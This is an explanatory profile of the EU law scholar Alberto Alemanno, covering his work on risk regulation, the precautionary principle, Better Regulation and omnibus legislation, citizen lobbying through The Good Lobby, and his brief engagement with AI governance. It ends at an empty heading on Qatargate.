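# Alberto Alemanno on EU risk regulation, lobbying and the governance of AI

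## Who is Alberto Alemanno, and what does he work on?

Alberto Alemanno is an Italian legal scholar who teaches European Union law at HEC Paris, a French business school. He writes about lobbying and democracy in the EU, and about risk regulation, which is law that limits possible harm to health, safety, the environment or rights before it occurs. He founded and still edits the European Journal of Risk Regulation, an academic quarterly. He also founded The Good Lobby, an organisation that campaigns for tighter rules on corporate influence and helps citizens' groups to lobby. His more recent work on technology companies and artificial intelligence draws on both interests. The EU regulates AI chiefly through the AI Act of 2024, which imposes stricter duties on riskier uses and models.

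### Career

Alemanno holds a doctorate in international economic law from Bocconi University in Milan and qualified as an attorney in New York in 2004. From 2005 to 2009 he clerked at the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, which gives the final interpretation of EU law. His HEC Paris staff biography, *Alberto Alemanno*, and the College of Europe in Bruges, where he also teaches, give the same dates. He was an associate professor at HEC by December 2009, according to *A New Journal ("European Journal of Risk Regulation")* (2009), the call for papers for his journal's first issue. Since 2011 he has been Jean Monnet Professor, a title the EU awards to promote teaching about European integration.

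Alemanno set up the EU Public Interest Clinic with New York University's law school in 2013. In a law clinic, students work on real cases for free. Alemanno's clinic worked for organisations, while most European clinics helped individuals. In NYU Law's *Q&A*, a December 2017 interview, he counted more than 15 client organisations, including Amnesty International, and more than 20 projects. The students challenged unpaid internships in Belgium before the European Committee of Social Rights on behalf of the European Youth Forum. They also filed a complaint against all 28 states then in the EU over their secrecy in choosing judges for the Court of Justice, where Alemanno had worked.

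His Harvard connection is more recent. HEC Paris lists a Democracy Fellowship at the Ash Center, a research centre on democratic government, from 2024 to 2026, though only HEC gives the 2026 end date. An author's note at GLOBALCIT, a citizenship-law research site, lists him as a Democracy Fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School for 2024–25. *Visiting Scholars 2024-2025*, from Harvard's Center for European Studies, separately lists him as a visitor for autumn 2024.

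### Risk as a legal subject

Much of Alemanno's earlier published work is about food, tobacco and alcohol. He co-edited books on the European Food Safety Authority and on "lifestyle risks", wrote about Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, and won a prize in 2013 for an article on plain cigarette packaging and intellectual property law. In 2010 he convened a workshop on the volcanic ash cloud that had closed much of Europe's airspace that spring. With both ash clouds and cigarettes, an authority must decide how much to restrict people now because of harm that may come later. In *The Birth of the European Journal of Risk Regulation*, Alemanno (2010) defined risk regulation broadly enough to include both, covering threats "whether industrial or natural, voluntary or involuntary", and considered it arguably the most important part of EU internal market law.

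Lawyers in this field separate risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment is the scientific question of what harm something can do, at what exposure, and how likely that harm is. Risk management is the political question of what to do about it, given the costs, the alternatives and what the public will accept. EU food law assigns these tasks to different bodies. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority assess the risk, and the Commission and national governments decide how to respond. In 2021, for instance, the Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the white food colouring titanium dioxide safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The Authority had no power to ban the additive. The Commission banned it in 2022 with the member states' backing, but could have asked for lower doses or waited for better data instead.

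The line is less clear than the legislation suggests. A scientist deciding how much evidence is enough to report a hazard is also judging whether a false alarm or a missed hazard would be worse. The line is even harder to maintain when the harm is to rights. Católica Law's *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (2026), an article by other scholars, traces how EU digital policy has moved away from scientific evidence and the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before science has settled whether a serious harm is real. Policy now measures risk against constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy. If that is right, anyone assessing a digital risk must first define what counts as an injury to free expression, for example, and toxicology has no method for doing that.

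### From risks to the making of laws

Over the 2010s, Alemanno's attention gradually shifted from the content of such rules to the people who shape them. In 2014 he published an article on openness as a principle of EU law. In 2015 he co-edited *Nudge and the Law*, a book on behavioural science in regulation, and was also writing about the democratic consequences of a planned EU–US trade agreement. The trade work falls about halfway between the two interests, since it dealt with regulatory cooperation but his concern was who would take part. *Lobbying for Change*, his book for a general readership, followed in 2017. By the time of his Vienna fellowship, which IWM's *Europe's Futures Fellow 2023/24* describes, his project was about citizens' place in the EU as a whole rather than any particular product or hazard.

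Understanding this part of his work requires knowing how EU laws are made. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose them. Under its own Better Regulation rules, the Commission normally invites evidence, consults the public and writes an impact assessment, which compares the expected effects of the policy options, before the commissioners approve a proposal. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council, where national ministers sit. Each may amend it, and it becomes law once both have adopted the same wording. They mostly agree on that wording in "trilogues", closed meetings between negotiators from the three institutions. Many laws leave details for the Commission or technical standards bodies to settle later.

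Lobbyists can try to influence a proposal at each of these stages. The early ones are probably the most valuable, because officials who haven't started drafting have no text to defend. At that stage, companies and NGOs answer consultations, sit in the Commission's expert groups and ask for meetings with commissioners' staff. In the Parliament, they lobby the rapporteur, the member who steers a proposal through committee, and supply amendments ready to table. To influence the Council, they have to persuade national ministries across 27 capitals, which favours organisations that can pay for staff in many of them. Trilogues are closed to the public, so contacts matter more there. After a law is adopted, lobbying continues over guidance, standards and deadlines.

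A current dispute concerns "omnibus" packages, single proposals that amend several laws at once, which the Commission has used heavily since January 2025. In *New TI EU report reveals EU courted US and select business interests*, an article for The Good Lobby, Giufrè (2026) relays findings from Transparency International's EU office. According to those findings, the Commission, which writes the first draft of EU laws, deferred to American and selected business interests when it set out to loosen sustainability rules, while justifying the change as relief for small firms. Both organisations campaign on lobbying, and Transparency International has been a client of Alemanno's clinic, so the two sources are not independent of each other.

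Alemanno took up digital power as another case of the same problem. In 2018 he wrote an editorial, "How to Counter Fake News?", for the March issue of the European Journal of Risk Regulation. That spring he complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the EU's Disinformation Review violated freedom of expression. In 2026 he and Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam invited papers on data centres. In their call, published by IViR, that university's information-law institute, they wrote, "To govern the data centre is, in tangible form, to govern AI itself." He has been slower to address AI in his longer scholarly writing. His publication list at HEC Paris has no title about AI, though its newest dated entry is from 2021.

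### The European Journal of Risk Regulation

Alemanno announced the "birth" of the European Journal of Risk Regulation in March 2010, although the journal counts its years from 2009. The dates differ because the call for research, business analysis and policy insights went out in December 2009, with the first issue promised for spring 2010. He founded the journal because rules protecting health, safety, security and the environment had grown into a large body of law, in the EU and in its member states, and raised institutional problems of their own. He added that the international success of these rules was making the EU a global regulator in practice.

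Lexxion, a Berlin legal press, published the early volumes, and Cambridge University Press took over in 2017. The journal comes out four times a year and has been free to read since the 2025 volume. It covers food, medicines, chemicals, new technologies, finance, natural disasters and terrorism, and includes full articles, case notes and short reports.

The European Journal of Risk Regulation's coverage of AI began with a June 2015 conference at the University of St. Gallen on systems that make decisions autonomously. Burri and Wildhaber (2017) presented five articles from it in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Man and the Machine*. A 2019 special issue, which opens with *Law in the Face of Disruptive Technology*, covered the transparency of AI systems alongside Airbnb, 3D printing and genetic engineering. By September 2022 the journal had a symposium on algorithmic regulation and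 AI risks (European Journal of Risk Regulation, 2022). Its *Special Issue on Charting the Landscape of Automation of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) included articles on the AI Act as administrative law and on large language models in public offices. The journal has also published direct criticism of the Act in *Risks Without Rights*, which argues that risk categories fixed in advance go out of date and notes that the spread of large language models forced legislators to reopen the text before they had finished it.

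Other scholars wrote those pieces, and Alemanno does not necessarily share their arguments. An editor-in-chief has a large say in which subjects get a special issue, so the growth in AI coverage is fair evidence that he thinks AI belongs in the field, but poor evidence of what he thinks should be done about it. Submissions go through double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The board listed in the December issue of the European Journal of Risk Regulation (2023) was also professionally mixed and included Commission and Parliament officials, a Court of Justice staff member, practising lawyers, consultants and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

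Alemanno signed *CfP: Special issue of the European Journal of Risk Regulation* (2025), a call for papers on omnibus legislation. It welcomes work that is "critical, supportive, or ambivalent", but it also describes omnibus acts as having become "vehicles for substantive deregulatory policy change" and says the Parliament accepts them "quiescently". Contributors therefore know the guest editor's opinion before they write, which blind review does not prevent.

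### Campaigner, adviser, candidate

That call went out in November 2025. In February 2026, more than 50 professors of European law responded to a Commission consultation on Better Regulation, warning the Commission not to turn the omnibus shortcuts into standard practice. The Good Lobby's press release on their submission, *Academics warn of back door move to institutionalise deregulation* (2026), quotes Alemanno, the organisation's founder, accusing the Commission of "weaponising geopolitical threats to dismantle the standards that protect us". In *Codifying Better Regulation*, an HEC research paper on the same consultation, he makes much the same charge in more academic language, writing of ad hoc departures that are becoming standard practice. He has therefore been a journal editor, academic author and campaigner on this subject. He is open about this and there is nothing improper in it,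 but his scholarship on omnibus laws comes from a party to the dispute, and its evidence needs checking with that in mind.

He also ran for the Italian Senate in the March 2018 election with Più Europa, a liberal and strongly pro-EU party led by Emma Bonino. He received 5,613 preference votes and did not win a seat.

Some of Alemanno's advisory work is for the institutions he criticises. The European Parliament commissioned his *Towards a permanent citizens' participatory mechanism in the EU*, which European Sources Online's *Alemanno, Alberto* dates to September 2022. According to HEC Paris, he also advises the Commission, the OECD, the World Health Organization, several states and dozens of NGOs, and sits on boards including those of Access Info Europe and the campaigning movement We Move.

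HEC Paris, his employer, credits Alemanno with designing three reforms that EU decision-makers later took up: the directive protecting whistleblowers, an independent ethics body and a commissioner responsible for future generations. Only the whistleblower claim has support from outside HEC, and that support comes from Alemanno himself, who told NYU Law in 2017 that his students had drafted "the first EU directive" on the subject for Transparency International. The students had written a model text. The Commission published its own proposal in April 2018, and the Parliament and the Council amended it before adopting the directive in 2019. Neither HEC nor the interview shows how much of the students' draft ended up in the directive.

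## How does he think the law should handle uncertain risks?

Alemanno would let public authorities restrict something before science has proved it harmful, as long as they follow a set procedure and a court can check that they did. He came to this view through case law. In *The Shaping of European Risk Regulation by Community Courts*, he argued that the EU's founding treaty had not provided for risk regulation and that judges had built much of it. More recently, he has demanded similar discipline when the EU removes protections, which has put him in conflict with the Commission.

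### How the courts limit precaution

The precautionary principle emerged in German law in the 1970s, and the EU adopted it in the Maastricht Treaty, which does not define it. The European Parliament's research service found no universally accepted definition elsewhere either (EPRS, 2015). Interpretations differ mainly over how much scientific uncertainty should prompt authorities to act.

The courts had to settle the meaning of the precautionary principle case by case. Alemanno traces the principle back to Sandoz, a 1983 judgment on vitamins added to food. The Court of Justice held that each member state could choose its own level of health protection while the science was unsettled and no common EU rules existed. He also gives weight to the judgments of the 1990s on mad cow disease, although they never name the principle. In *The Shaping of the Precautionary Principle by European Courts*,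 he credits the judges with "turning a mere state of mind into a general principle of Community law". They also decided which authorities may rely on it and when.

The Pfizer judgment of 2002, case T-13/99, shows how the test works. Farmers were feeding pigs and poultry low doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to speed their growth. Bacteria in the animals could become resistant to it, and if that resistance reached bacteria in people, related medicines might stop working. Denmark banned the additive in January 1998. That July an EU scientific committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council nevertheless withdrew approval for it and three other antibiotics in December, about six months before another group of EU scientists was due to report on resistance.

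Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the case. Pfizer and Alpharma, which made another of the four antibiotics, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to annul the ban. Times Higher Education reported that the companies accused the EU institutions of pursuing "zero risk" for political reasons instead of making a thorough scientific assessment.

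The court first held that an authority must obtain expert advice that is excellent, independent and transparent, but doesn't have to follow it. Scientists have no democratic mandate, so politicians, who answer to voters, must decide how much risk is acceptable. If they depart from the experts' conclusion, they need reasons of comparable scientific quality. The judges accepted the reasons the Council gave, which came from parts of the committee's own opinion and from reports by other national and international bodies.

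The judges then asked whether the risk was more than hypothetical. An authority can't ban a product on conjecture, and it can't demand zero risk, since no product would pass. But it doesn't have to prove that the harm is real. The data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk, and the court found that they did.

The court then considered proportionality, or whether the ban went further than its aim justified. Pfizer argued that the Council should have waited for more research or chosen a milder measure. The court would overturn the ban only if it was manifestly inappropriate, and it held that the Council could put public health before a company's losses. Finally, a precautionary measure must stay open to revision as evidence comes in. The regulation required the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000. Pfizer and Alpharma both lost, and from 2006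 the EU banned all antibiotics used to promote growth.

### Where he thinks the judges went wrong

Alemanno approves of the conditions but complains that judges don't enforce them. He made this argument in *European Court of Justice Fails to Scrutinize Precautionary Principle* (2011), an essay in The Regulatory Review on the Gowan judgment. Gowan sold the pesticide fenarimol. According to a case summary by InforMEA, a UN database of environmental law, the scientific assessment favoured fenarimol and the Commission first proposed approving it without restrictions. The Commission then restricted it severely, and the Court of Justice upheld the restrictions.

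Alemanno argues that the Court "paid lip service" to the conditions without checking whether the Commission had met them. In his view, it should have examined the risk assessors' work and asked how the final decision followed from it, but it only glanced at a mixed set of evidence gathered by the policymakers. He wants judges to check the process that produced the science, not redo the science themselves, and he thinks precaution loses credibility when they don't check. He draws on Pfizer to argue that courts must review more than scientific accuracy, but he also lists it among the cases in which authorities used the precautionary principle "as a shield".

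Alemanno may overstate what the law required. He writes in his essay that settled case law allows precaution only after "a complete risk assessment", but the Pfizer judges accepted that a full assessment may be impossible in the time available. An authority that had to complete one first could rarely act early, which is the purpose of the precautionary principle. The principle's boundaries remain contested. In *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies*, a recent study of how EU courts apply precaution, Ferri still finds some of its structural aspects unclear.

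The standard objection to the precautionary principle is that regulators who follow it consider the risks of a product but ignore the risks of going without it. A ban removes the product's benefits, and people may switch to something worse. Farmers who lose a growth promoter, for instance, may end up treating more sick animals with medicinal antibiotics. Cass Sunstein, who has sat on the board of Alemanno's journal, made the best-known version of this objection. He argued that the principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because doing nothing can also cause serious harm. The lawyer Joakim Zander, who compared how several countries apply the principle, found that a broad, open-ended version can make protective measures inconsistent and inefficient. He would keep the principle but require risk assessment, cost–benefit analysis and a study of the new risks that each measure creates.

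EU law answers this objection in principle. The Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution, which the Pfizer judges largely endorsed, calls for authorities to compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting. Waiting for proof can also be more dangerous than acting. Antibiotic resistance, for example, is hard to reverse once it has spread, and the conclusive evidence may be patients whose infections no longer respond to treatment. Alemanno's defence of the precautionary principle depends on courts making authorities carry out that comparison. By his account the court in Gowan failed to do so, so the objection still applies to precaution as the EU sometimes practises it. Stricter review would also have a drawback, since a manufacturer with good lawyers could use every procedural step to delay a restriction.

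### Impact assessments as evidence

The Commission's Better Regulation rules call for evidence in EU lawmaking generally, not just in the regulation of hazardous products. *Better Regulation as Soft Law* (2022) describes the programme as an agenda for making law simpler, more transparent, better in quality and less burdensome. "Soft law" means rules that are not fully binding, so someone outside the Commission may have to notice when it breaks them.

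In *The Better Regulation Initiative at the Judicial Gate* (2009), Alemanno asked what would happen if the Commission skipped an impact assessment or did one badly, while most scholars were still debating whether the initiative was a good idea. He looked first at the Impact Assessment Board, which reviewed assessments within the Commission at the time, and then at the courts. A company challenging a law can use the impact assessment to argue that a milder option would have worked, and a judge can use it to test the law without doing the economic analysis from scratch. In the subtitle, he called the initiative a possible "Trojan Horse" because the Commission was creating material that others could use against it. He expected this danger to make the Commission follow its own rules.

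Alemanno drew on two Court of Justice judgments from 2010. In Vodafone, the Court upheld EU caps on mobile roaming charges, using the Commission's impact assessment to find them proportionate. In Afton, a chemicals company challenged limits on a metallic fuel additive. The limits had not been in the Commission's proposal, but the Court held that an impact assessment does not bind the Parliament or the Council, and upheld them partly on precautionary grounds. Alemanno concluded in *A Meeting of Minds on Impact Assessment* that these studies, written to help legislators, could also serve as an "aid to court". He developed the idea in a handbook chapter. *How courts can support RIA* (Montin, 2013), which announced the chapter, summarized its thesis as being that policymakers and judges do different but complementary work.

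Later case law partly supports his view. EU legislators don't always need an impact assessment, as Lowet explains in a commentary on a more recent ruling, but they must be able to show a court the "basic facts" behind a law. Judges have been stricter with measures that the Commission adopts alone. In May 2018 the General Court annulled most of the EU's restrictions on fipronil, an insecticide, because the Commission had not assessed their consequences. On the same day it upheld restrictions on three other insecticides harmful to bees. The fipronil ruling benefited a chemicals company, but it is close to what Alemanno had in mind in 2009.

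By 2015 he was worried about a different use of the same tools. That May the Commission published a package extending impact assessment and consultation, and proposed an agreement committing the Parliament and the Council to similar standards. The Commission had some reason to complain about the other two institutions. *How Much Better is Better Regulation?* (Alemanno, 2015) cites the Commission's own count for 2007 to 2014, when it produced more than 700 impact assessments, while the Parliament assessed about 20 of its amendments and the Council assessed none. An amendment can change a law's effects completely, so assessing only the first draft can miss much of what the final law will do.

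Alemanno called the attempt legitimate but had "serious doubts" about whether it respected the balance of powers between the institutions. The Parliament and the Council have a political right to amend, and the treaty requires only the Commission to consult broadly. If they must justify amendments by the Commission's methods, the Commission gains influence over a stage of lawmaking that belongs to them. He also noted that a new chance to comment while impact assessments are being prepared appeared to come from an American request in trade talks.

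Others had suspected for years that the programme was partly intended to reduce the number of rules. Wiener (2006), in *Better Regulation in Europe*, thought it well-founded but saw "Procrustean deregulation" in parts of it, meaning cuts made to meet a target regardless of a rule's purpose. Wiener, who later wrote with Alemanno on regulatory oversight, wanted assessments to give benefits as much attention as costs.

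### Omnibus I

The Commission presented its first omnibus package on 26 February 2025 without a public consultation or a full impact assessment, which again raised the question of what happens when it skips such steps. Omnibus I weakened one law that makes companies report on their social and environmental effects and another that makes them look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. The final directive, adopted a year later, exempted many companies and deleted the duty to adopt a climate transition plan.

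In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared it. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026), in *By invitation only*, a report for Transparency International EU, say the Ombudsman criticised the opaque choice of participants in closed meetings and the small number of NGOs among them. One of those meetings, a roundtable on 6 February 2025, replaced a public consultation. The campaign group needed 17 months and a formal appeal under the EU's access-to-documents rules to get the participant list.

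Of the 110 organisations on the list, at least two-thirds represented business and 13 described themselves as NGOs. Leaving aside EU-wide associations, the participants came from only 12 of the 27 member states. Twelve participants were missing from the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbying organisations. The report also counts the published meetings of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner in charge of simplification, and his staff, and those of Jörgen Warborn, who steered the package through the Parliament. Small and medium-sized firms and their representatives accounted for less than 4% of these meetings, although relief for such firms was a main justification for the package.

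The Commission says it consulted properly, pointing to "intense outreach to stakeholders". In October 2025 it said it speaks with "workers, businesses, and citizens". It has also cited urgency, which its guidelines accept as a reason for skipping steps. It does not have to publish meetings when it has itself asked for information or expertise, which Kergueno and colleagues call a loophole.

The figures are good evidence of who attended, but weaker evidence of who changed the law. Companies have to carry out these duties, so a meeting about burdens will naturally attract them, and small firms may have spoken through general business federations, which the count puts in another category. ExxonMobil, which met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable, later said the supply-chain law had been "modified because of our advocacy", but companies have reasons to exaggerate their influence. The Parliament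 and the Council also had to approve the result. Even so, the Commission chose whom to invite instead of holding a public consultation open to anyone.

Omnibus I counts against Alemanno's 2009 expectation that the threat of review would discipline the Commission. Meuwese's *Regulatory Review of European Commission Impact Assessments* (2017) lists the Ombudsman, the courts, the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board and the EU's auditors among the bodies that review the Commission's work. None of them stopped Omnibus I. The Ombudsman can criticise but cannot annul a law, and a court would probably look for the basic facts behind the directive before considering the lack of an impact assessment. The Commission set out revised Better Regulation rules in April 2026. According to Kergueno and colleagues, these let a single commissioner grant exemptions from consultation and do not require balance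 in closed "reality checks" with selected organisations.

### What he wants to keep

In his essay *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* (November 2026), Alemanno wrote that simplification "may be necessary", but that deregulation "is no substitute for building capacity". He fears that Europe will give up its ability to set protective rules in the name of competitiveness. The Good Lobby campaigns on the subject and runs a project called the Deregulation Monitor.

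The November essay links the word "deregulation" to a Guardian article of 27 May 2026 about plastic bottle caps, which Alemanno also wrote, as HEC Paris' *How the plastic bottle cap became a parable* confirms. EU law requires the caps of plastic drinks bottles to stay attached so that people don't drop them as litter, and the rule has often been mocked. Alemanno used it to argue that EU regulation is a strategic asset that has changed how companies behave worldwide. Dismantling such standards, he argued, would weaken Europe's economic sovereignty and mainly benefit American interests. He sounded less confident about the reach of EU rules in November, when he wrote that their spread abroad had "delivered far less" than promised.

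The caps are an awkward example for Alemanno, who asks for evidence. In *What do fixed bottle tops achieve?*, the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a cap is only 2–3% of a bottle's plastic and that the hinge adds a little more. Dutch litter counts show far fewer loose caps since 2021. But a deposit scheme cut loose bottles by 80% over the same period, and people usually return bottles with their caps on. Nobody has rigorously separated the two effects. A rule can influence manufacturers around the world and still do little about litter, and Alemanno's own approach to impact assessment would require checking both.

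### When the state steers choices

Nudges, which change how choices are presented without banning options or changing prices much, are harder to recognise as law than bans or reporting duties. A government that enrols workers in a pension unless they opt out changes what most of them will do without forbidding anything. Alemanno edited *Nudge and the Law* (2015) with Anne-Lise Sibony, a fellow scholar of EU law, to examine what such methods mean for European law. A year earlier, he and the lawyer Alessandro Spina published "Nudging Legally", on the "checks and balances" that behavioural regulation needs.

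They start from the view that a public authority that steers people is using public power, even if it issues no order. A nudge may never lead to a fine, a refused permit or another decision that people would usually challenge in law, and people can't contest an influence they haven't noticed. Nudges therefore need the safeguards that apply to other regulation. A government would need legal authority for the pension default and evidence that it helps the people it affects. It would also have to be open about using the default, and a court would have to be able to review it. Alemanno makes much the same demands of precautionary bans.

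Companies also steer choices, often against the customer's interest, and the law can stop them. Plain cigarette packaging, the subject of Alemanno's prize-winning article, removes a design meant to attract smokers. Since June 2014, EU consumer law has protected online shoppers from paying for extras they accepted only through a box the seller had already ticked. To apply "Nudging Legally" to manipulative digital design, legislators have to impose duties on companies directly, because checks on public power don't bind private platforms. The EU did this in its 2022 Digital Services Act, which forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users.

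## How would he change who gets to influence EU law?

In his 2017 book *Lobbying for Change*, Alemanno treats lobbying as a legitimate part of democracy, but one that companies do far more of than anyone else. Rather than abolish it, he proposes citizen lobbying, in which ordinary people use professional lobbyists' methods to influence policy between elections.

The book opens with a part called "The Problem", whose headings include "Nobody Speaks for You" and "Nobody Teaches You". In HEC Paris' *Find your voice and take back your power!*, a page promoting the book, Alemanno says that people who think the system is rigged are right, because most meetings between decision-makers and outsiders are with corporations. *Become a Successful Citizen-Lobbyist in 10 Simple Steps* (Alemanno, 2018) offers lobbying as a third option besides voting and running for office, since elections are infrequent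 and few people run. He rejects referendums, which he thinks ultimately give leaders more power. He expects citizen lobbyists to grow more realistic as they learn about the trade-offs policymakers face, and makes the more ambitious suggestion that populism will disappear once people overcome their polarisation.

Most of the book is a ten-step guide. The steps are to pick a battle, do the homework, map the lobbying environment, write a lobbying plan, pick allies, settle who pays, plan the media work, meet decision-makers face to face, monitor the result and its implementation, and follow the lobbying rules. The step on the lobbying plan takes up about sixty pages and the one on who pays takes up four.

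### One campaign, step by step

The campaign for an EU law on whistleblowers, one of the book's examples, shows how the steps work. Employees who report wrongdoing risk dismissal or prosecution, and in 2016 some member states gave them almost no protection. The homework was to find a legal basis for such a law, because the Commission usually answered that the EU treaties gave it none. Alemanno and another legal scholar, Vigjilenca Abazi, found one in the treaty articles on working conditions. To show the Commission that a directive could be written, Abazi, Alemanno and colleagues (2016) set out a complete draft in *Whistleblower Protection in the Public and Private Sector in the European Union*.

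Their main ally was the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, which published the draft and later paid for further legal analysis by Abazi. *Blowing the Whistle in the EU*, a student study by Ivardi Ganapini and Rick of how the issue reached the EU's agenda, found that Transparency International had urged the group to act. For the media step, the group launched the draft in May 2016, during the trial of Antoine Deltour, who had leaked Luxembourg's tax deals with multinationals. Greens/EFA's *Whistleblower protection* (2016) also pointed to the recent Panama Papers leak. For the face-to-face step, a Commission official gave members of the Parliament her view of the idea that week, and Agence Europe's *Is Commission changing position on whistle-blowers directive?* (2016) reported surprise that she did not seem to oppose it.

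The group then held a four-month public consultation on the draft (Greens/EFA, 2016). It published a revised version in April 2018, less than two weeks before the Commission's proposal.

Ashoka, a network of social entrepreneurs that made Alemanno a fellow in 2019, goes further than HEC Paris in crediting him with the directive, saying the draft "now serves as the EU's first legal directive" on the subject. The documents support only the smaller claim that he co-wrote a model law, since the 2016 draft credits the legal text to Abazi and Alemanno. *Whistleblower Protection in the Public and Private Sectors in the European Union* (Abazi, Bartlett Quintanilla and colleagues, 2018) credits him with co-writing the original version but not the update.

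The directive also differs from both drafts. The 2018 draft covered any serious misconduct, whether or not it was illegal, and warned against closed lists of subjects. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) protects people who report "breaches of Union law" and rests on treaty articles for separate fields such as transport and the environment, not on those about working conditions. The Greens wanted whistleblowers to be free to choose whether to report to their employer, the authorities or the press. The Commission proposed reporting in stages, according to Agence Europe's *Draft horizontal directive protecting whistleblowers envisages a step-by-step reporting mechanism*. The final law still attaches conditions to going public.

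The draft probably mattered most by putting the subject on the agenda. whistleblowerprotection.eu's *Half a decade of whistleblower directive advocacy* (2021), an account by a coalition of unions and NGOs, dates the movement in Parliament from the draft's publication. Abazi, in *Whistleblowing In the European Union*, also thinks public participation had considerable influence on the directive, though she co-wrote the draft and is not a neutral judge. But Parliament had been asking for a law since 2013, and the leaks had made inaction embarrassing.

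Most people would not think of two legal scholars and a parliamentary group as ordinary citizens. Aubin (2017), in *Book Review*, recommended *Lobbying for Change* but doubted that the people who most need change could manage the research it requires. She added that if better-educated volunteers take up causes for them, the volunteers end up deciding what is best for the community. Protest may be easier for people with little time or training, though Alemanno considers it less likely to change the system.

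### What The Good Lobby does

The Good Lobby is partly an answer to that problem. Alemanno founded it in 2015 as a volunteer nonprofit and turned it into a social enterprise with offices in Brussels, Milan, Paris and Madrid. When an NGO can't afford a lawyer or a public affairs consultant, The Good Lobby looks for professionals who will do the work for free. It also runs workshops based on the ten steps and a summer academy where corporate lobbyists and NGO leaders study together. It reports training more than 1,000 people from over 100 organisations in 2024.

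The Good Lobby's *Pro Bono* page lists 283 matched cases and at least 6,000 hours of donated work, valued at €4.1 million. That is nearly €700 an hour, so the total seems to reflect what expensive firms charge. These figures don't show whether an NGO won anything. Ashoka reported about 60 projects a year, but The Good Lobby's own entry in the Transparency Register, with accounts for 2020, listed 114 since 2018.

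Some of the claimed victories are doubtful. Ashoka calls the end of mobile roaming charges a major success of Alemanno's law clinic, but the EU was capping those charges years before the clinic opened, as the Vodafone case shows. The Good Lobby says the EU got its first commissioner for intergenerational fairness "thanks to" a coalition called the Future Generations Initiative, without showing what the coalition contributed.

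Its academic network, The Good Lobby Profs, is more candid about the limits of free legal expertise. Its review of 2025 reports that the Court of Justice refused to let the organisation intervene in a case about Polish judges, because defending judicial independence was not a specific enough interest. The Commission had also not replied to its complaint about democratic backsliding in Slovakia.

The Good Lobby gets part of its money from the corporate world it wants to hold to account. It asks the public for donations and offers membership to law firms and consultancies, some of which presumably also lobby for companies. Its largest research project, the Tracker, started in 2020 with a grant from the HEC Foundation. Porticus, the philanthropic organisation of the family behind the clothing chain C&A, has funded the Tracker since 2023.

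### Rating the raters

Many investors use ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Alemanno wants those ratings to cover lobbying. A company could cut its own emissions while paying a trade association to fight climate laws. Vanham (2023) set out Alemanno's case in *Why lobbying should be included in ESG ratings*, but noted that companies already find ESG surveys a nightmare to fill in.

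The Tracker does not rate companies. It rates 27 ESG data providers, reporting standards and voluntary codes on how much they ask companies to reveal about their political activity. The Good Lobby (2025) published the second edition, which Alemanno wrote with Hamish Stewart and Dieter Zinnbauer. They put 30 questions to each standard and award up to 200 points:

| Category | Points |
|---|---|
| Lobbying and advocacy | 52 |
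| Lobbying policies and positions | 37 |
| Political contributions | 25 |
| Governance of the standard itself | 23 |
| Commitment to sustainable lobbying | 20 |
| Employees and internal policy | 17 |
| Influence through third parties | 16 |
| General disclosure | 10 |

Most questions have a yes-or-no answer. A standard earns 10 points if it covers what a company spends on its own lobbyists, and 5 if it covers academic chairs, research centres and think tanks. The weights are a matter of judgement. Surprisingly, a standard earns only 3 points for covering whether staff came from similar jobs in the public sector, the "revolving door" that Alemanno has campaigned against.

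Between the 2023 and 2025 editions, the average score rose from 31% to 36% of the maximum. The authors think the Tracker helped by raising expectations. But the standards' publishers also supplied more information about their methods, and the list of standards changed, so the rise may partly reflect better data. A high score means only that a standard includes the right questions. The Good Lobby points out that nearly all of these standards rely on what companies report about themselves.

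### Barroso and the revolving door

José Manuel Barroso, president of the Commission until 2014, became chairman of Goldman Sachs International in July 2016. Former commissioners then needed approval for new jobs only in the first 18 months after leaving office, and he had waited 20 months. After protests, the Commission consulted its ethics committee, whose members it had appointed. The committee criticised Barroso's judgement but found no breach of his treaty duty to behave with integrity, partly because he had promised not to lobby for the bank. The Commission took no formal decision.

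In October 2017 Barroso met Jyrki Katainen, a vice-president of the Commission, who recorded it publicly as a meeting with Goldman Sachs. The European Ombudsman was already examining several complaints, including one from Alemanno. In March 2018 she found that the Commission's failure to take a formal decision was maladministration, and recommended that it send the case back to the ethics committee. The Commission refused, and she closed the inquiry that July with her criticism on record.

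Alemanno therefore won the argument but got no remedy, because the Ombudsman can't bind the Commission. The rules did change in February 2018, when the waiting period became two years for commissioners and three for presidents. The Commission had announced that reform before the Ombudsman reached her finding, so the wider outcry deserves more credit than any one complaint.

The Transparency Register has a similar weakness. It asks organisations that lobby the EU to declare their interests and spending, and Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* puts their number at over 17,000. According to LobbyFacts' *Disclaimer*, the Council joined the scheme only in 2021, and registration is voluntary but brings incentives. Unregistered lobbyists can't get a pass to the Parliament, for instance. Corporate Europe Observatory's *LobbyFacts, relaunched EU data website, reveals major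 companies have increased lobby spending* (2022) judged that 71% of the entries declaring the highest spending were probably wrong, mostly because the sums looked inflated. At least 380 other registrants had declared no budget when they probably should have.

### Qatargate and the ethics body

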